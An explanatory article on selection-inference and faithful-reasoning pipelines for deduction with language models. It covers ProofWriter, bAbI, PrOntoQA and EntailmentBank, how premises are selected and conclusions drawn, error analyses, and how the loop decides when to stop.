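# Selection-inference and faithful-reasoning pipelines for deduction with language models

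## Deduction from written rules, and why each step is split in two

A selection-inference pipeline makes a language model (a program trained to continue text) answer questions by deduction. It calls the model many times on small jobs, rather than having it produce everything in one go. In one call, the model picks a few statements from a given text. In another, it receives only those statements and writes a single conclusion from them. The pipeline adds the conclusion to the text and repeats the process until the answer appears. The selected statements and the conclusions form a written proof, which a person can check line by line.

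Three systems of this kind appeared in 2022. *FaiRR* (Sanyal, Singh and Ren, March 2022) split the picking into two parts, one for rules and one for facts. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, May 2022) gave the method its name, SI for short, and its simplest form. The preprint reports 50 test tasks, while the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023 reports 46. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, August 2022) trained each module for its own job and added two more, one to decide when to stop and one to guide a search over alternative proofs.

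### The task

Each problem supplies a context, which is a set of statements in plain English. Some are facts about particular things. Others are rules of the form "if this, then that". A question then asks whether some further statement follows. Creswell and Shanahan print a problem small enough to work by hand in the supplement to their August paper. It has five sentences, numbered 0 to 4, and asks whether the lion is nice, which takes one step. Adding a sixth sentence, rule 5 in the table, makes room for a second step (the wording of the others is slightly shortened):

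| Number | Kind | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | rule | If something is rough, it visits the lion. |
| 1 | fact | The cow visits the lion. |
| 2 | fact | The lion visits the cow. |
| 3 | fact | The cow is rough. |
| 4 | rule | If something visits the cow and the cow visits the lion, the lion is nice. |
| 5 | rule | If something is nice, it visits the lion. |

The question for this longer version is whether "The lion visits the lion" is true. This statement is not among the six sentences, but it follows from them in two steps. First, with the lion as the "something" in rule 4, facts 1 and 2 each meet one of the rule's two conditions, so the lion is nice. Then rule 5 applies to this new statement, so the lion visits the lion.

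The depth of a question is the number of steps in its shortest proof, so this one has depth 2. A statement already in the context has depth 0. The gold proof is the one that comes with a dataset, and researchers compare a model's steps against it.

Sentences 0 and 3 are distractors that the proof doesn't use. They still allow a valid step: the cow is rough, so by rule 0 the cow visits the lion. This step is useless because fact 1 already states its conclusion. A larger context allows many more valid but useless steps.

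Some questions have no proof either way. For example, the six sentences prove neither "The cow is nice" nor its opposite. Under a closed-world assumption, whatever has no proof counts as false, so the answer is False. Under an open-world assumption, the answer is Unknown, and False would require a proof that the cow is not nice. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) supplies its problems in both versions. A closed-world False often means only that no proof exists, so a system that writes proofs has no chain of steps to write down or train on. Creswell and Shanahan therefore used only open-world problems that come with a proof, so that every answer is True or False.

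### Where the problems come from

Programs can write problems like the lion's by the hundred thousand. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, February 2020) established the method. Its generator randomly creates up to 16 facts and 9 rules in logical notation, derives every consequence, chooses questions at each depth and turns the whole into English with templates. The ProofWriter dataset, from December 2020, fixes some inconsistencies in the earlier data and adds the open-world version. It has five parts of about 100,000 questions each, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Tafjord and colleagues list every possible proof of each answer. Some questions in the deepest part have more than 3,000 proofs, so a step missing from one gold proof may well belong to another.

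bAbI is older and broader. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, built its 20 tasks from a simulated world in which characters walk about and pick things up, and most answers are a single word. Task 15 tests deduction: sheep are afraid of wolves, Gertrude is a sheep, so what is Gertrude afraid of? Task 16 tests induction, where the model has to guess a swan's colour from that of another swan. In most of the other tasks the rule is unstated, as Clark and colleagues point out; a model has to have learned that someone who went to the hallway is now in the hallway. The vocabulary is tiny, about 150 words. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025), which still works with these tasks, notes that this suits systematic evaluation but may limit how far results carry over.

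*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA in October 2022, after the first SI paper. Each problem is a question about one individual in a small, generated hierarchy of concepts. For example, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, and no carnivore is herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous. Each problem has exactly one proof, and every step uses modus ponens, which concludes "x is B" from "all A are B" and "x is A".

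EntailmentBank, by contrast, was written by people. For *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) paid trained annotators for about 600 hours of work on 1,840 proof trees, which lead from general science facts to the answers to grade-school exam questions. The average tree has 3.2 steps, and the longest have 17. The standard for a step is looser than in logic, because a conclusion need only be one that "a person would typically infer". One version of the task adds 15 to 20 irrelevant sentences to the relevant ones.

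Test sentences about rough cows and nice lions are useful because a model can't answer them from memory. Nothing it has read about lions settles whether this lion visits itself. But a model that has read a great deal about erosion may answer a science question from memory and never use the context. Saparov and He make this argument against judging reasoning by real-world questions, and PrOntoQA can use invented concepts for that reason. However, success on these artificial sentences is weak evidence about ordinary prose, where the rules are rarely so explicit.

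### Forward chaining and the earlier methods

The hand-worked proof above used forward chaining. It started from the given statements and repeatedly found a rule whose conditions the context satisfied, then added that rule's conclusion to the context, until it reached the question. Backward chaining starts from the question, here "The lion visits the lion", and looks for rules that could produce it. Rule 0 could if the lion were rough, but no sentence supports that. Rule 5 could if the lion were nice, which leads back to rule 4 and its two facts. In *LAMBADA*, Bhatia, Kim and Xu (2023) classify SI as a forward method and object that the number of possible forward steps explodes as proofs get longer.

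A conventional logic program does either kind of chaining without error, but only if someone first translates the sentences into formal notation. Clark and colleagues found few systems that could reliably translate a text of several sentences into logic, and asked whether a neural network could work on the English directly. Their network read the context and the question together and output true or false in one pass. It gave no proof, so a user could not tell whether it had deduced the answer or reached it through a shortcut that happened to work.

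Writing out the proof in the same pass as the answer helps only a little. The "all-at-once" model of Tafjord and colleagues produces a single string with the answer before the proof, so the proof cannot have contributed to the answer. Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge that such a proof may not match the steps the model would take.

Chain-of-thought prompting reverses the order, so the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) prompted the model to do this by putting a handful of worked examples in front of the question. When the steps came after the answer instead, the model did about as well as with no steps at all. The team also read 50 chains that had led a Google model, LaMDA, to correct answers on school mathematics problems, and found 48 of them sound. That is better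 than some later criticism of the technique suggests, though it covers only correct answers, in arithmetic, from one model. Creswell and Shanahan object that a single model has the question and everything else in view throughout, so it can bring in "facts" that the context does not contain, or reach the answer by some route other than the steps it writes.

The pipeline's closest predecessor is the second, iterative method in the ProofWriter paper. The model receives the context without the question and writes one consequence of applying a single rule, along with the numbers of the sentences it follows from. A program appends the consequence to the context and calls the model again. The program repeats this until the model outputs "None", then looks for the question, or its negation, among the results. The training data follow the same pattern, so a context *C* with consequences *I*₁, *I*₂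 and *I*₃ yields four training examples: from *C* to *I*₁, from *C* and *I*₁ to *I*₂, from *C*, *I*₁ and *I*₂ to *I*₃, and from all of these to "None".

In the lion example this would be quick, since the six sentences have only two new consequences. The deepest ProofWriter contexts have nine or ten consequences on average and as many as 21, and the method derives all of them whatever the question. Tafjord and colleagues call it "inefficient and unguided", and they warn that a context which grows at every round may become too long for the model to take in.

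Sanyal and colleagues raise a subtler complaint. In each round, the iterative model writes the conclusion before its supporting sentences. It would output "The lion is nice" and then "4, 2, 1". All six sentences were available to it when it wrote the conclusion, so nothing guarantees that it used those three. Tafjord and colleagues had described these proofs as faithful by definition, because they consist of steps that the model really took. This is true of the order of the conclusions, but the model adds the premises for each conclusion afterwards. Creswell and Shanahan were less troubled by this. In their comparison of methods, they credit ProofWriter with valid reasoning but fault it for handling only true-or-false questions and for assembling its proof at the end.

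### The loop

SI puts the premises first and makes the conclusion depend on them. Write *q* for the question and *C*₀ for the original context. In the notation of Creswell and Shanahan, round *k* of the loop consists of three operations:

1. Selection: *s*ₖ = Select(*q*, *C*ₖ)
2. Inference: *i*ₖ = Infer(*s*ₖ)
3. Update: *C*ₖ₊₁ = *C*ₖ ∪ {*i*ₖ}

Infer receives only the selection *s*ₖ, not the question or the rest of the context.

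On the lion problem, the selection module receives the question and all six sentences and should pick sentences 4, 2 and 1. The inference module receives those three and writes "The lion is nice", which is added to the context as a seventh sentence. In the next round, the selection module should pick rule 5 and the new sentence, and the inference module writes "The lion visits the lion". FaiRR reaches the same conclusion with three modules instead of two. The first picks rule 4, the second receives that rule with the facts and the question and picks facts 2 and 1, and the third combines the rule and the facts.

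*Selection-Inference* opens its case for the split with a survey of 50 reasoning tasks. Language models did fairly well on questions that needed one step and badly on those that needed several in a row. It therefore makes sense to let an ordinary program manage the sequence of steps and to ask the model for only one step at a time.

The inference module receives a narrow input to prevent shortcuts. A model that sees the question can write down a plausible answer and present it as a deduction. Creswell and Shanahan saw this in a rival system that wrote whole proofs with the question in view. The last line of its proofs often helped to answer the question but did not follow from the statements above it. An inference module that never receives the question cannot fit its conclusion to the question in this way. The same restriction answers the complaint against ProofWriter, because the module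 has no premises other than those written in the proof.

Giving the question to the selection module saves work because the pipeline can pursue relevant consequences and skip the rest. Sanyal and colleagues add that the module that writes conclusions runs faster on a few sentences than on a full context. When an answer is wrong, a reader can see whether the fault lay in the selection or in the conclusion.

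Splitting each step in two does not guarantee a correct conclusion. Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge that an inference module given two unrelated statements may produce nonsense. The split also doesn't solve the problem of choosing a useful step, which SI leaves entirely to the selection module. If that module picks sentences 0 and 3, the inference module will correctly conclude that the cow visits the lion, but the proof will be no further along. Saparov and He later found that OpenAI's GPT-3 models went wrong at this kind of choice. Their individual steps were mostly valid, but when several valid steps were available, they often took one that led away from the answer.

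## Choosing premises and drawing one conclusion

Selecting premises is the harder part of each step. The selection module must find two or three sentences among as many as 25, and the right ones may share few words with the question. Researchers have built this module in four ways, ranging from the loosest, where the model writes out the premises itself, to the strictest, where it can only answer yes or no for each sentence in the context.

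### Letting the model write its premises

The first version of SI ran on a model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Gopher family, with no further training. The *Selection-Inference* team specified the task through a prompt, a text placed in front of each problem, which held five worked examples. Every example has a context, a question and a selection in a fixed form of words:

*first statement*. We know that *second statement* and *third statement*. Therefore,

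On ProofWriter problems, the first statement is a rule and the others are the facts that meet its conditions. On bAbI problems, all the statements may be facts. The new context and question come after the examples, and the model continues from there.

Multi-step problems need two kinds of worked example, some in which the conclusion answers the question and others in which it is only an intermediate step. One printed example asks whether Dave is not quiet. Nice people are quiet, and Dave is nice if he is smart. The right selection for the first step is therefore the rule about being smart and nice, even though it does not mention quietness. The conference version of *Selection-Inference* acknowledges that prompting works poorly with this mixture of examples because early and final steps follow different patterns.

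The simplest way to use such a prompt is to let the model write whatever comes next, but when the team tried this, the model often made up facts. The conference version gives a clear example from its chain-of-thought baseline, in which the model writes freely in the same format. In the context, Greg is a white frog and Brian is a green rhino, and the question was the colour of Julius, who is also a frog. The model wrote that Brian was a frog and concluded that Julius was green. This conclusion fits the premises the model wrote, so a reader who didn't compare them with the context would miss the error.

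### Scoring every sentence

The team's remedy was to use the model as a judge of sentences that already exist. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To score a sentence *x* as the next part of a selection, a program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens:

score(*x*) = Σⱼ log P(*x*ⱼ | *p*, *C*ₖ, *q*, *s*, *x*₁ … *x*ⱼ₋₁)

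Here *p* is the prompt with the worked examples, *C*ₖ the current context, *q* the question, and *s* whatever the selection already contains. The sum is the sentence's log-likelihood, which is always negative. The program adds the sentence whose score is closest to zero to the selection, then scores all the sentences again to choose the next one. Since every candidate comes from the context, the selection cannot contain an invented fact.

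The program must also detect when a selection is complete, because some ProofWriter rules need one fact and others need two. The team tried several ways to do this. One was to add the string ". Therefore," to the sentences being scored and end the selection when that string scored highest. The team also allowed at most two facts per selection.

The table shows the first step of the lion problem, where the question is whether the lion visits the lion. The log-likelihoods are invented to illustrate the procedure, and the best score in each column is in bold.

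| Option | First pick | Second pick | Third pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: if rough, visits the lion | −8.4 | −13.0 | −12.6 |
| 1: the cow visits the lion | −12.0 | −3.6 | **−2.8** |
| 2: the lion visits the cow | −12.3 | **−3.2** | −7.5 |
| 3: the cow is rough | −13.1 | −5.9 | −6.2 |
| 4: if something visits the cow and the cow visits the lion, the lion is nice | **−7.1** | −14.2 | −13.9 |
| 5: if nice, visits the lion | −7.9 | −12.8 | −12.5 |
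| ". Therefore," | −15.0 | −9.5 | −4.0 |

The program picks rule 4, then fact 2, then fact 1. The selection now has the two facts rule 4 needs, and the program passes it to the inference module. If rule 4 had needed only one fact, ". Therefore," should have scored highest in the third column.

A plain sum penalizes long sentences because each extra token adds a negative number. This puts rule 4 at a disadvantage, since it is several times as long as fact 3. The team tested whether dividing by length would help when a model scores the answer options of multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy was 67.9% with the division and 68.3% without it, so they kept plain sums, though the result may differ for premises.

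### Why one premise at a time can go wrong

This procedure is greedy because it takes the best-scoring option at each pick and never goes back. Suppose rule 5 had scored −6.8 on the first pick, slightly ahead of rule 4 at −7.1. This mistake would be easy to make because rule 5 ends with the question's words, "visits the lion". Rule 5 would then stay in the selection, even though it applies only to something nice and no sentence yet establishes that anything is nice. The program would still have to add whichever option scored best on the next pick, say fact 2 at −9.0.

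Rule 5 with fact 2 has a total of −15.8, while rule 4 with facts 2 and 1 has a better total, −13.1, even though it includes an extra sentence. A program that compared complete selections would therefore have chosen correctly. The greedy program never compares them, and no later pick can remove rule 5.

Comparing complete selections takes a lot of computation. A context of 25 sentences has 2,625 sets of one, two or three sentences, whereas three greedy picks need only about 75 scores. Each round adds a sentence to the context, so after five rounds there are 4,525 sets. In *LAMBADA*, Kazemi and colleagues object to forward chaining partly because of this growth.

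To test the effect of the growing context, selection-inference (SI) was run with PaLM 540B, a much larger Google model, on five-step PrOntoQA problems. Individual inferences succeeded less often in later rounds than in early ones. This happened even though the steps are easy, each needing just one rule and one fact because every PrOntoQA rule has only one condition. The growing context may not be the only cause, since by the later rounds it also contains the conclusions of any earlier mistakes.

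A poor selection does not always ruin the proof, because the pipeline can select again in the next round. In one bAbI example, the question is the colour of Greg, a lion. The selection module first picked two facts about a grey swan, from which the inference module concluded that swans are often grey. This conclusion was useless but harmless, and in the next round the selection module picked facts about a white lion, which led to the right answer. A false conclusion does more damage because it stays in the context and is treated like the original facts. Extra rounds also help only if the selection module picks something new. They helped less on ProofWriter problems of depth 2 than at depth 1, because the selections varied too little from round to round.

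To check how well the prompted modules worked, two members of the team read 50 solutions from each of five bAbI tasks and judged whether each selection was logically valid and whether the inference followed from it. Tasks 1, 2 and 3 involve finding where a person or an object is, using one, two and three facts respectively, in chronological order. The table gives the percentages for SI and for chain-of-thought prompting with the same worked examples.

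| bAbI task | Valid selection, chain of thought | Valid selection, SI | Correct inference, chain of thought | Correct inference, SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one fact | 100 | 100 | 52 | 96 |
| 2: two facts | 12 | 24 | 16 | 24 |
| 3: three facts | 4 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 15: deduction | 68 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| 16: induction | 52 | 62 | 52 | 58 |

The first row is the best evidence here for splitting the step in two. Both methods always chose valid premises on task 1, but the separate inference module drew the right conclusion nearly twice as often. On tasks 2 and 3, SI fails mainly at selection. To find a football, for instance, the selection module has to work out who held it last and where that person went afterwards, from a list in which everybody keeps moving. The raters were the paper's own authors, so some caution is warranted, but the gap on task 1 is too large for a few doubtful judgements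 to explain.

### Sentence labels

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task, allows a faster method. *Selection-Inference* used it in a final experiment, and Creswell and Shanahan made it standard in their August system. A program numbers the sentences of the context, and the model refers to them only by number, in the same fixed form as before. For the first step of the lion problem, it should write "sent 4. We know that sent 2 and sent 1." The program then replaces each label with its sentence.

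The printed training example continues with "Therefore, the lion is nice", so the selection model also learns to write a conclusion. The program discards that conclusion and keeps only the labels. The inference module, which has not received the question, writes the conclusion that is added to the context.

Labels share the main advantage of scoring, since a number can only refer to a sentence that exists. They are also much quicker, because the model writes one short string instead of scoring the whole context for every premise. The model learns how many premises to select as it learns from the training examples which sentences go together, so the number of premises no longer needs a limit or a special option.

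Each step of a gold proof becomes one training example for the selection model, so the two-step lion problem gives two. In the first, the context has its original six sentences and the target is sentences 4, 2 and 1. In the second, the context also contains "The lion is nice", and the target is rule 5 with that new sentence. The sentences added to the context in training are always correct conclusions. In use, the inference module's output is added instead, including its mistakes, which the selection model was not trained on.

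Training the selection model in the May experiment took 40,000 training steps with 16 examples each, or 50 hours on one Google TPU chip. The trained model reproduced the gold selection more than 80% of the time for most problem depths, and did best on problems that needed few reasoning steps. It struggled most with the first selection in a deep problem. The team attributes this to the planning required, since the model has to choose a rule whose use will become clear only several steps later.

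A selection counts as correct only if it matches the gold string exactly, so a step from a different but equally good proof counts as an error, as would the same two facts in the opposite order. The true rate of useful selections is therefore probably higher than the reported figure. Still, errors add up over several steps. If each selection were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five selections in a five-step problem would be right only 33% of the time.

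One of the printed failures shows a planning error after fine-tuning. The proof needed three steps: the lion visits the bear, so it chases the mouse; it chases the mouse, so it is green; it is green, so it visits the mouse. The modules got the first two right. In the third round, the selection model selected the same rule and fact as in the second, and the inference module again produced the conclusion that the lion was green. The pipeline stopped there, one step short of the answer, although every inference was valid.

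Creswell and Shanahan's selection model samples its output, so it can produce several different selections for one step, and their search method uses these alternatives.

### FaiRR's classifiers

Sanyal and colleagues built FaiRR's selection modules from RoBERTa, a language model that labels parts of a text, so the modules generate no text themselves. The first module, the rule selector, receives the statement in question and all the facts and rules, with a separator token before each rule. It selects one rule by marking the separator before it as positive, or stops the process by marking a token at the start of the input.

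The second module, the fact selector, receives the statement, the chosen rule and all the facts, but none of the other rules. It decides separately whether to accept each fact. It should accept two facts for a rule with two conditions, such as rule 4 in the lion problem, and one for a rule with one condition. A third module, the knowledge composer, receives the rule and the accepted facts and writes the conclusion. It is a T5 model, from the same family as ProofWriter's model.

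Sanyal and colleagues trained the modules separately, on examples they made from ProofWriter's training data. Each ProofWriter example has the whole context as input and a conclusion, a rule and a fact as output. They split it into three training examples, one for each module. The rule selector learns to pick the rule from all the rules and facts, the fact selector learns to pick the right fact given that rule and the facts, and the composer learns to generate the conclusion from the rule and the fact.

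Like the scoring method, FaiRR chooses a rule before choosing the facts. It is less likely to choose a rule that can't be applied, because its rule selector receives all the facts as input and can learn to avoid rules whose conditions they don't meet. However, FaiRR needs a context already sorted into facts and rules. This is easy with ProofWriter, whose generator produces the two separately. It would be harder with EntailmentBank, where science sentences such as "a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes" can serve as either. SI doesn't need this sorting, because its sentence labels work on any numbered list.

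### Drawing the conclusion

The inference module has a much simpler task. In the prompted version, each worked example has the same form as a selection but continues past "Therefore," to a conclusion. The prompt ends with the selection for the current step, which the model completes. A program keeps only the first sentence of the output, because language models often keep writing.

The inference module's prompt leaves out the question and the unused part of the context, so the conclusion can't depend on how the question is phrased. ProofWriter includes questions about both a statement and its negation, such as "the lion is nice" and "the lion is not nice". If the same premises are selected for both, the module gets the same input. If the input included the question, the module could learn to favour whichever version was asked.

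Leaving out the rest of the context matters too, as Sanyal and colleagues found when they tested ProofWriter's iterative model, which reads the full context. They took problems the model had got wrong, deleted every sentence the inference didn't need, and then restored the deleted sentences a few at a time.

In one case, the reduced context contained only the rule that blue people are quiet and the fact that Chris is blue. The model correctly wrote that Chris is quiet. When the context also included "Steve is blue", the model wrote that Dave is quiet, citing the rule and the fact about Chris, although nobody called Dave appears in the problem. In another case, the rule was that anyone who likes the artist visits the grandmother, and the fact was that the grandmother likes the artist. Given only those two sentences, the model correctly concluded that the grandmother visits the grandmother.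 Given eight, it wrote that the artist visits the grandmother, citing the fact that the artist likes the grandmother, which does not meet the rule's condition. Given sixteen, it produced a broken string of words and sentence numbers.

Sanyal and colleagues picked these cases because the model had failed on them, so they don't show how often such errors occur. The cases also came from a version of the data with unfamiliar names. Chris and Steve were new to the model, and it seems to have fallen back on Dave, one of ProofWriter's usual names. The model could draw each of these conclusions when given only the right premises, but it went wrong when it had to find the premises and draw the conclusion in the same pass.

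### How accurate the inference module is

On ProofWriter, fine-tuning brought the inference module to over 99% accuracy in 300 training steps of 16 examples, or 4,800 examples in total, compared with 640,000 for the selection model. When Creswell and Shanahan tested their own inference module with valid selections from the dataset, it produced exactly the right sentence every time at depths 1, 2 and 3, and 99.9% of the time at depth 5.

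These scores are so high partly because the task is close to copying. Given a rule that furry things are big and the fact that Harry is furry, the module only has to take the second half of the rule and insert Harry's name. The scores also depend on familiar words. FaiRR's composer made some mistakes with new names, such as shortening "the racer" to "the race" and "the shoplifter" to "the shop", and writing "the oliver is young".

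In a related experiment, Sanyal and colleagues changed all the names in the test problems to names that were not in FaiRR's training data. FaiRR still answered 96.8% of the questions correctly. They then retrained one module at a time on data with such names. Most of the avoidable error came from the composer, the supposedly easy module. Retraining it raised accuracy to 98.5%, while retraining the rule selector raised it only to 97.3% and retraining the fact selector left it about the same, at 96.7%.

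Accuracy is harder to measure on EntailmentBank, where people wrote the gold conclusions and a correct answer may use different words, so Creswell and Shanahan report two other measures instead of exact match. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two sentences share in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that series by the length of each sentence and combines the two fractions into a score between 0 and 1. BLEURT is a language model trained on human ratings to judge how close two sentences are in meaning. The inference module had an average ROUGE-L score of 0.69, and 64% of its conclusions counted as correct under BLEURT, using a threshold of 0.28 from earlier work by Dalvi and colleagues.

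ROUGE-L can mark down a correct conclusion for small differences in wording. The conference version of *Selection-Inference* includes the conclusion "the toaster converts electrical energy into heat energy for toasting". The gold sentence has "a" in place of "the" and "to" in place of "into". Eight of the ten words match in order, so the conclusion scores 0.80.

The other is "a complete revolution of the sun around the earth takes one solar year". The module had received a sentence about planets going round their stars and reversed it. In the next step it wrote the same sentence with "sun" and "earth" exchanged. Comparing the two sentences gives 11 matching words out of 13, or 0.85, although only one has the earth going round the sun. An average of 0.69 therefore doesn't establish what percentage of the conclusions are right. The BLEURT figure is more useful because it is meant to track meaning,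 but it depends on the chosen pass mark. Both figures are compatible with a module that is much less reliable on science sentences than on generated rules.

On ProofWriter at least, selection is clearly the weaker module. The conference version calls it the main point of failure in the prompted system, though the team could not quantify this without labelled steps. Kazemi and colleagues found a similar division in LAMBADA, their backward-chaining system. When they replaced PaLM 540B with the 62-billion-parameter version, accuracy fell sharply in the two modules that compare a goal with every fact or every rule, but not in the module that breaks a goal into parts using one given rule or the one that checks whether that rule proves or disproves the goal. Comparing a goal with many facts or rules seems to need a larger model than working with a single given rule.

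### When the premises do not fit

The near-perfect scores on ProofWriter all come from valid selections. They leave open what the inference module does with premises from which nothing follows. One of the proofs printed with the May paper gives an example. The question is whether Erin is not quiet. The context states that Erin is green, rough and blue, and these are three of its rules:

- Rough things are white.
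- If Erin is smart and rough, she is white.
- Anything blue and white is not quiet.

The fine-tuned selection module picked the second rule and the facts that Erin is green and rough. The rule also requires her to be smart, and nothing in the context establishes that she is. The inference module still wrote "Erin is white". In the next round, the modules combined this with the third rule and the fact that Erin is blue, and concluded that Erin is not quiet.

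That answer is correct. Erin is white, because she is rough and rough things are white. The pipeline inferred this true statement from premises that don't support it, then used it in a valid step. A test that checked only the answer, or only the list of conclusions, would count the proof as a success.

Here the selection module wrongly chose "Erin is green" instead of "Erin is smart", and the inference module drew the rule's conclusion without checking its conditions. The second error is unsurprising because the inference module is trained only on steps from gold proofs, where the facts always satisfy the rule. A model can get every such example right by using the facts only as a source of names. The training data also has no examples where the right output is that nothing follows, and the loop has no way to handle such an output.

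The error in the greedy lion example could end the same way. The inference module would receive rule 5, that nice things visit the lion, and the fact that the lion visits the cow. If it handled them as the module in the Erin example handled its premises, it would write "The lion visits the lion". That is the statement in question, and it is true, but the proof would contain neither of the two steps that properly derive it. The written premises at least make such mistakes easy to find. Comparing the rule about Erin with the two facts beside it shows that one condition is missing.

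### Premise selection after 2022

Later work has studied premise selection as a separate task. In *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025) fine-tuned FLAN-T5-base (a compact Google model) and GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI, 2024) to find the smallest subset of a given set of statements that proves a given hypothesis. The subset must contain every premise the whole proof needs, whereas SI's selection covers only one step.

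Every statement takes one of the four forms of syllogistic logic, which relate two groups: all of the first group belong to the second, none do, some do, or some do not. For example, "all *a* are *b*", "all *c* are *d*" and "no *b* are *d*" together imply that no *a* are *c*. Invented words replace the letters, for the same reason as in PrOntoQA. The team generated the statements so that every provable hypothesis has exactly one smallest set of premises that proves it. This avoids the problem with ProofWriter, where a selection that differs from the gold one may still be good.

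After learning to find the premises for short chains of "all" statements, the models had reasonable, though limited, success with longer ones. Going from complex inferences to simpler ones was much harder, and models trained only on complex inferences lost a good deal of accuracy when they had to pick the premises for the simpler inferences those contain. A model might find all three premises that lead from *a* to *d* but fail to find the two that lead from *a* to *c*. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues conclude that such a model has not learned how the links of a chain combine.

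The result supports SI's practice of training on each step of a proof separately, since a selection module needs to recognise exactly these small inferences. The support is indirect because the experiment did not include SI. Accuracy also varied with the type of syllogism, from nearly perfect on some types to much lower on others, so a model with a good average can still regularly fail on some kinds of argument. Both models are small by the standards of 2026, and the strongest current ones may do better.

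Vargas Guzmán and colleagues pass the fine-tuned model's choice of premises as a suggestion to a conventional logic program, which constructs the proof by fixed rules and can search for other premises if the suggested ones aren't enough. A bad selection therefore slows the proof but can't put a false conclusion into it. In SI, the inference module receives the bad selection directly and generates a conclusion whether or not one follows.

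## Deciding when to stop and reading off the answer

The inference module writes a conclusion in every round, so the loop never ends by itself. A usable system needs a rule for stopping and a way to turn its conclusions into an answer, such as "True" or one option from a list.

### A fixed number of rounds

The first version of SI had no stopping rule. The *Selection-Inference* team ran the loop for one round on ProofWriter problems of depth 0, two rounds at depth 2, three at depth 3 and five at depth 5. These numbers came from the dataset, so the team in effect gave the system the length of the proof, which nobody would know for a new question. The conference version of *Selection-Inference* lists the number of steps among the algorithm's inputs and leaves halting to future work.

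Stopping after the known number of steps keeps the pipeline from adding mistakes to a finished proof, but a single wasted round leaves the proof incomplete. The lion problem takes two steps. If the selection module spends the first round on the useless step from sentences 0 and 3, the second round can establish that the lion is nice, but the loop ends before the pipeline can use that fact.

On bAbI, the pipeline's last conclusion was its answer. On ProofWriter, a program marked the statement True if the pipeline had derived it and False if it had not. The team had removed every problem whose answer was Unknown, so each remaining statement could be either proved or disproved, but the pipeline did not have to disprove a statement for the answer to be False.

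This rule gives credit for failure. A pipeline that derives nothing at all gets every False item right, and in this data half the items are False, because each statement appears a second time in negated form. Let *r* be the share of true statements that the pipeline derives, and *w* the share of false statements that it derives by mistake. Then:

accuracy = ½*r* + ½(1 − *w*)

If the pipeline never derives a false statement, *w* is 0 and accuracy cannot fall below 50%. An accuracy of 60% then means the pipeline derived only 20% of the true statements, and 75% means it derived half.

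Tafjord and colleagues used a stricter rule for their iterative model. In the open-world version, the answer is False only if the conclusions include the statement's negation, and Unknown if they include neither the statement nor its negation. A model that derived nothing would get no credit under this rule for a statement that the context disproves.

### Stopping by choice of token

FaiRR learns when to stop, since its rule selector can choose a stop token instead of a rule. After it stops, a solver with no learned parts checks whether the statement matches any of the conclusions letter for letter. The solver does the same for the statement's negation, which it makes by adding or removing "not". It has the same three possible answers as the iterative ProofWriter model.

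On the lion problem, the rule selector should choose rule 4, then rule 5, then the stop token. If it stops one round late, the solver still finds the answer because it searches every conclusion, not just the last. If it stops one round early, the only conclusion is that the lion is nice, and the solver wrongly answers Unknown.

Most of FaiRR's mistakes are of this second kind. Sanyal and colleagues drew 50 errors at random from each of two systems and compared the steps with the gold proofs:

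| Kind of error | FaiRR | ProofWriter, iterative |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped too early | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong conclusion from the chosen premises | 20% | 30% |
| Output that makes no sense | none | about 20% |

FaiRR's errors split 40 to 10, though percentages from 50 cases are rough. The problem grows with proof length. When Sanyal and colleagues trained FaiRR on problems of up to three steps and tested it on longer ones, it correctly answered 93.4% of three-step questions, 88.8% of four-step and 79.2% of five-step. They attribute the decline mainly to early stopping.

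They suggest that a rule selector with low confidence may learn that "a safer fallback is to stop generating rules". Their training method may add to this. When several rules could come next, they picked one at random as the target, so the selector learns to divide its probability among the candidates. Suppose it gives 70% to continuing, spread evenly over three suitable rules, and 30% to stopping. Each rule then has about 23%, so the stop token is chosen even though continuing is more likely overall.

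In the same test, FaiRR was right about 99.4% of the statements that have no proof either way. A system that stopped before its first step would also get all of these right, and they make up about 8,000 of the 20,000 test questions. A high score on unprovable statements is therefore little evidence of a system's ability unless it also scores high on long proofs.

### The two-stage halter

In the August system, a separate model called the halter decides when to stop. Creswell and Shanahan fine-tuned it from a 7-billion-parameter model in DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They designed it for multiple-choice questions, where a program can't simply search the conclusions for the right statement because that statement isn't given in advance. To get such questions, they created EntailmentBankQA by combining the proofs in EntailmentBank with the exam questions and answer options the proofs were based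 on.

After each round, the halter receives the question and the newest conclusion in this form:

*Question: {question} Given {inference}. Do you know the answer?*

If it outputs "No", the loop continues. If it outputs "Yes", the program calls the same model again with a second prompt:

*Given {inference}. Which of the following most closely matches: {choices}? Answer:*

The second prompt leaves out the question so that the halter has to work from the conclusion instead of answering from memory. The question in one printed example is what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The first conclusion is that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes, and the halter continues the loop. The second is that congestion usually decreases as the number of runways increases. The halter then outputs "Yes" and, given the four options, picks "increasing the number of runways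 at the airport".

The loop also has a limit on the number of rounds. If the halter has not accepted any conclusion by then, the system returns "Unknown". The published algorithm contains some slips: it sets up one counter and then uses another, passes the inference module a conclusion where it should pass a selection, and calls the halter once more after the loop has ended. A corrected version, with *K* as the limit, is:

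```
C ← C₀
repeat up to K times:
    s ← Select(q, C)
    i ← Infer(s)
    C ← C ∪ {i}
    if Halter(q, i) = "Yes":
        return Halter(i, choices)
return "Unknown"
```

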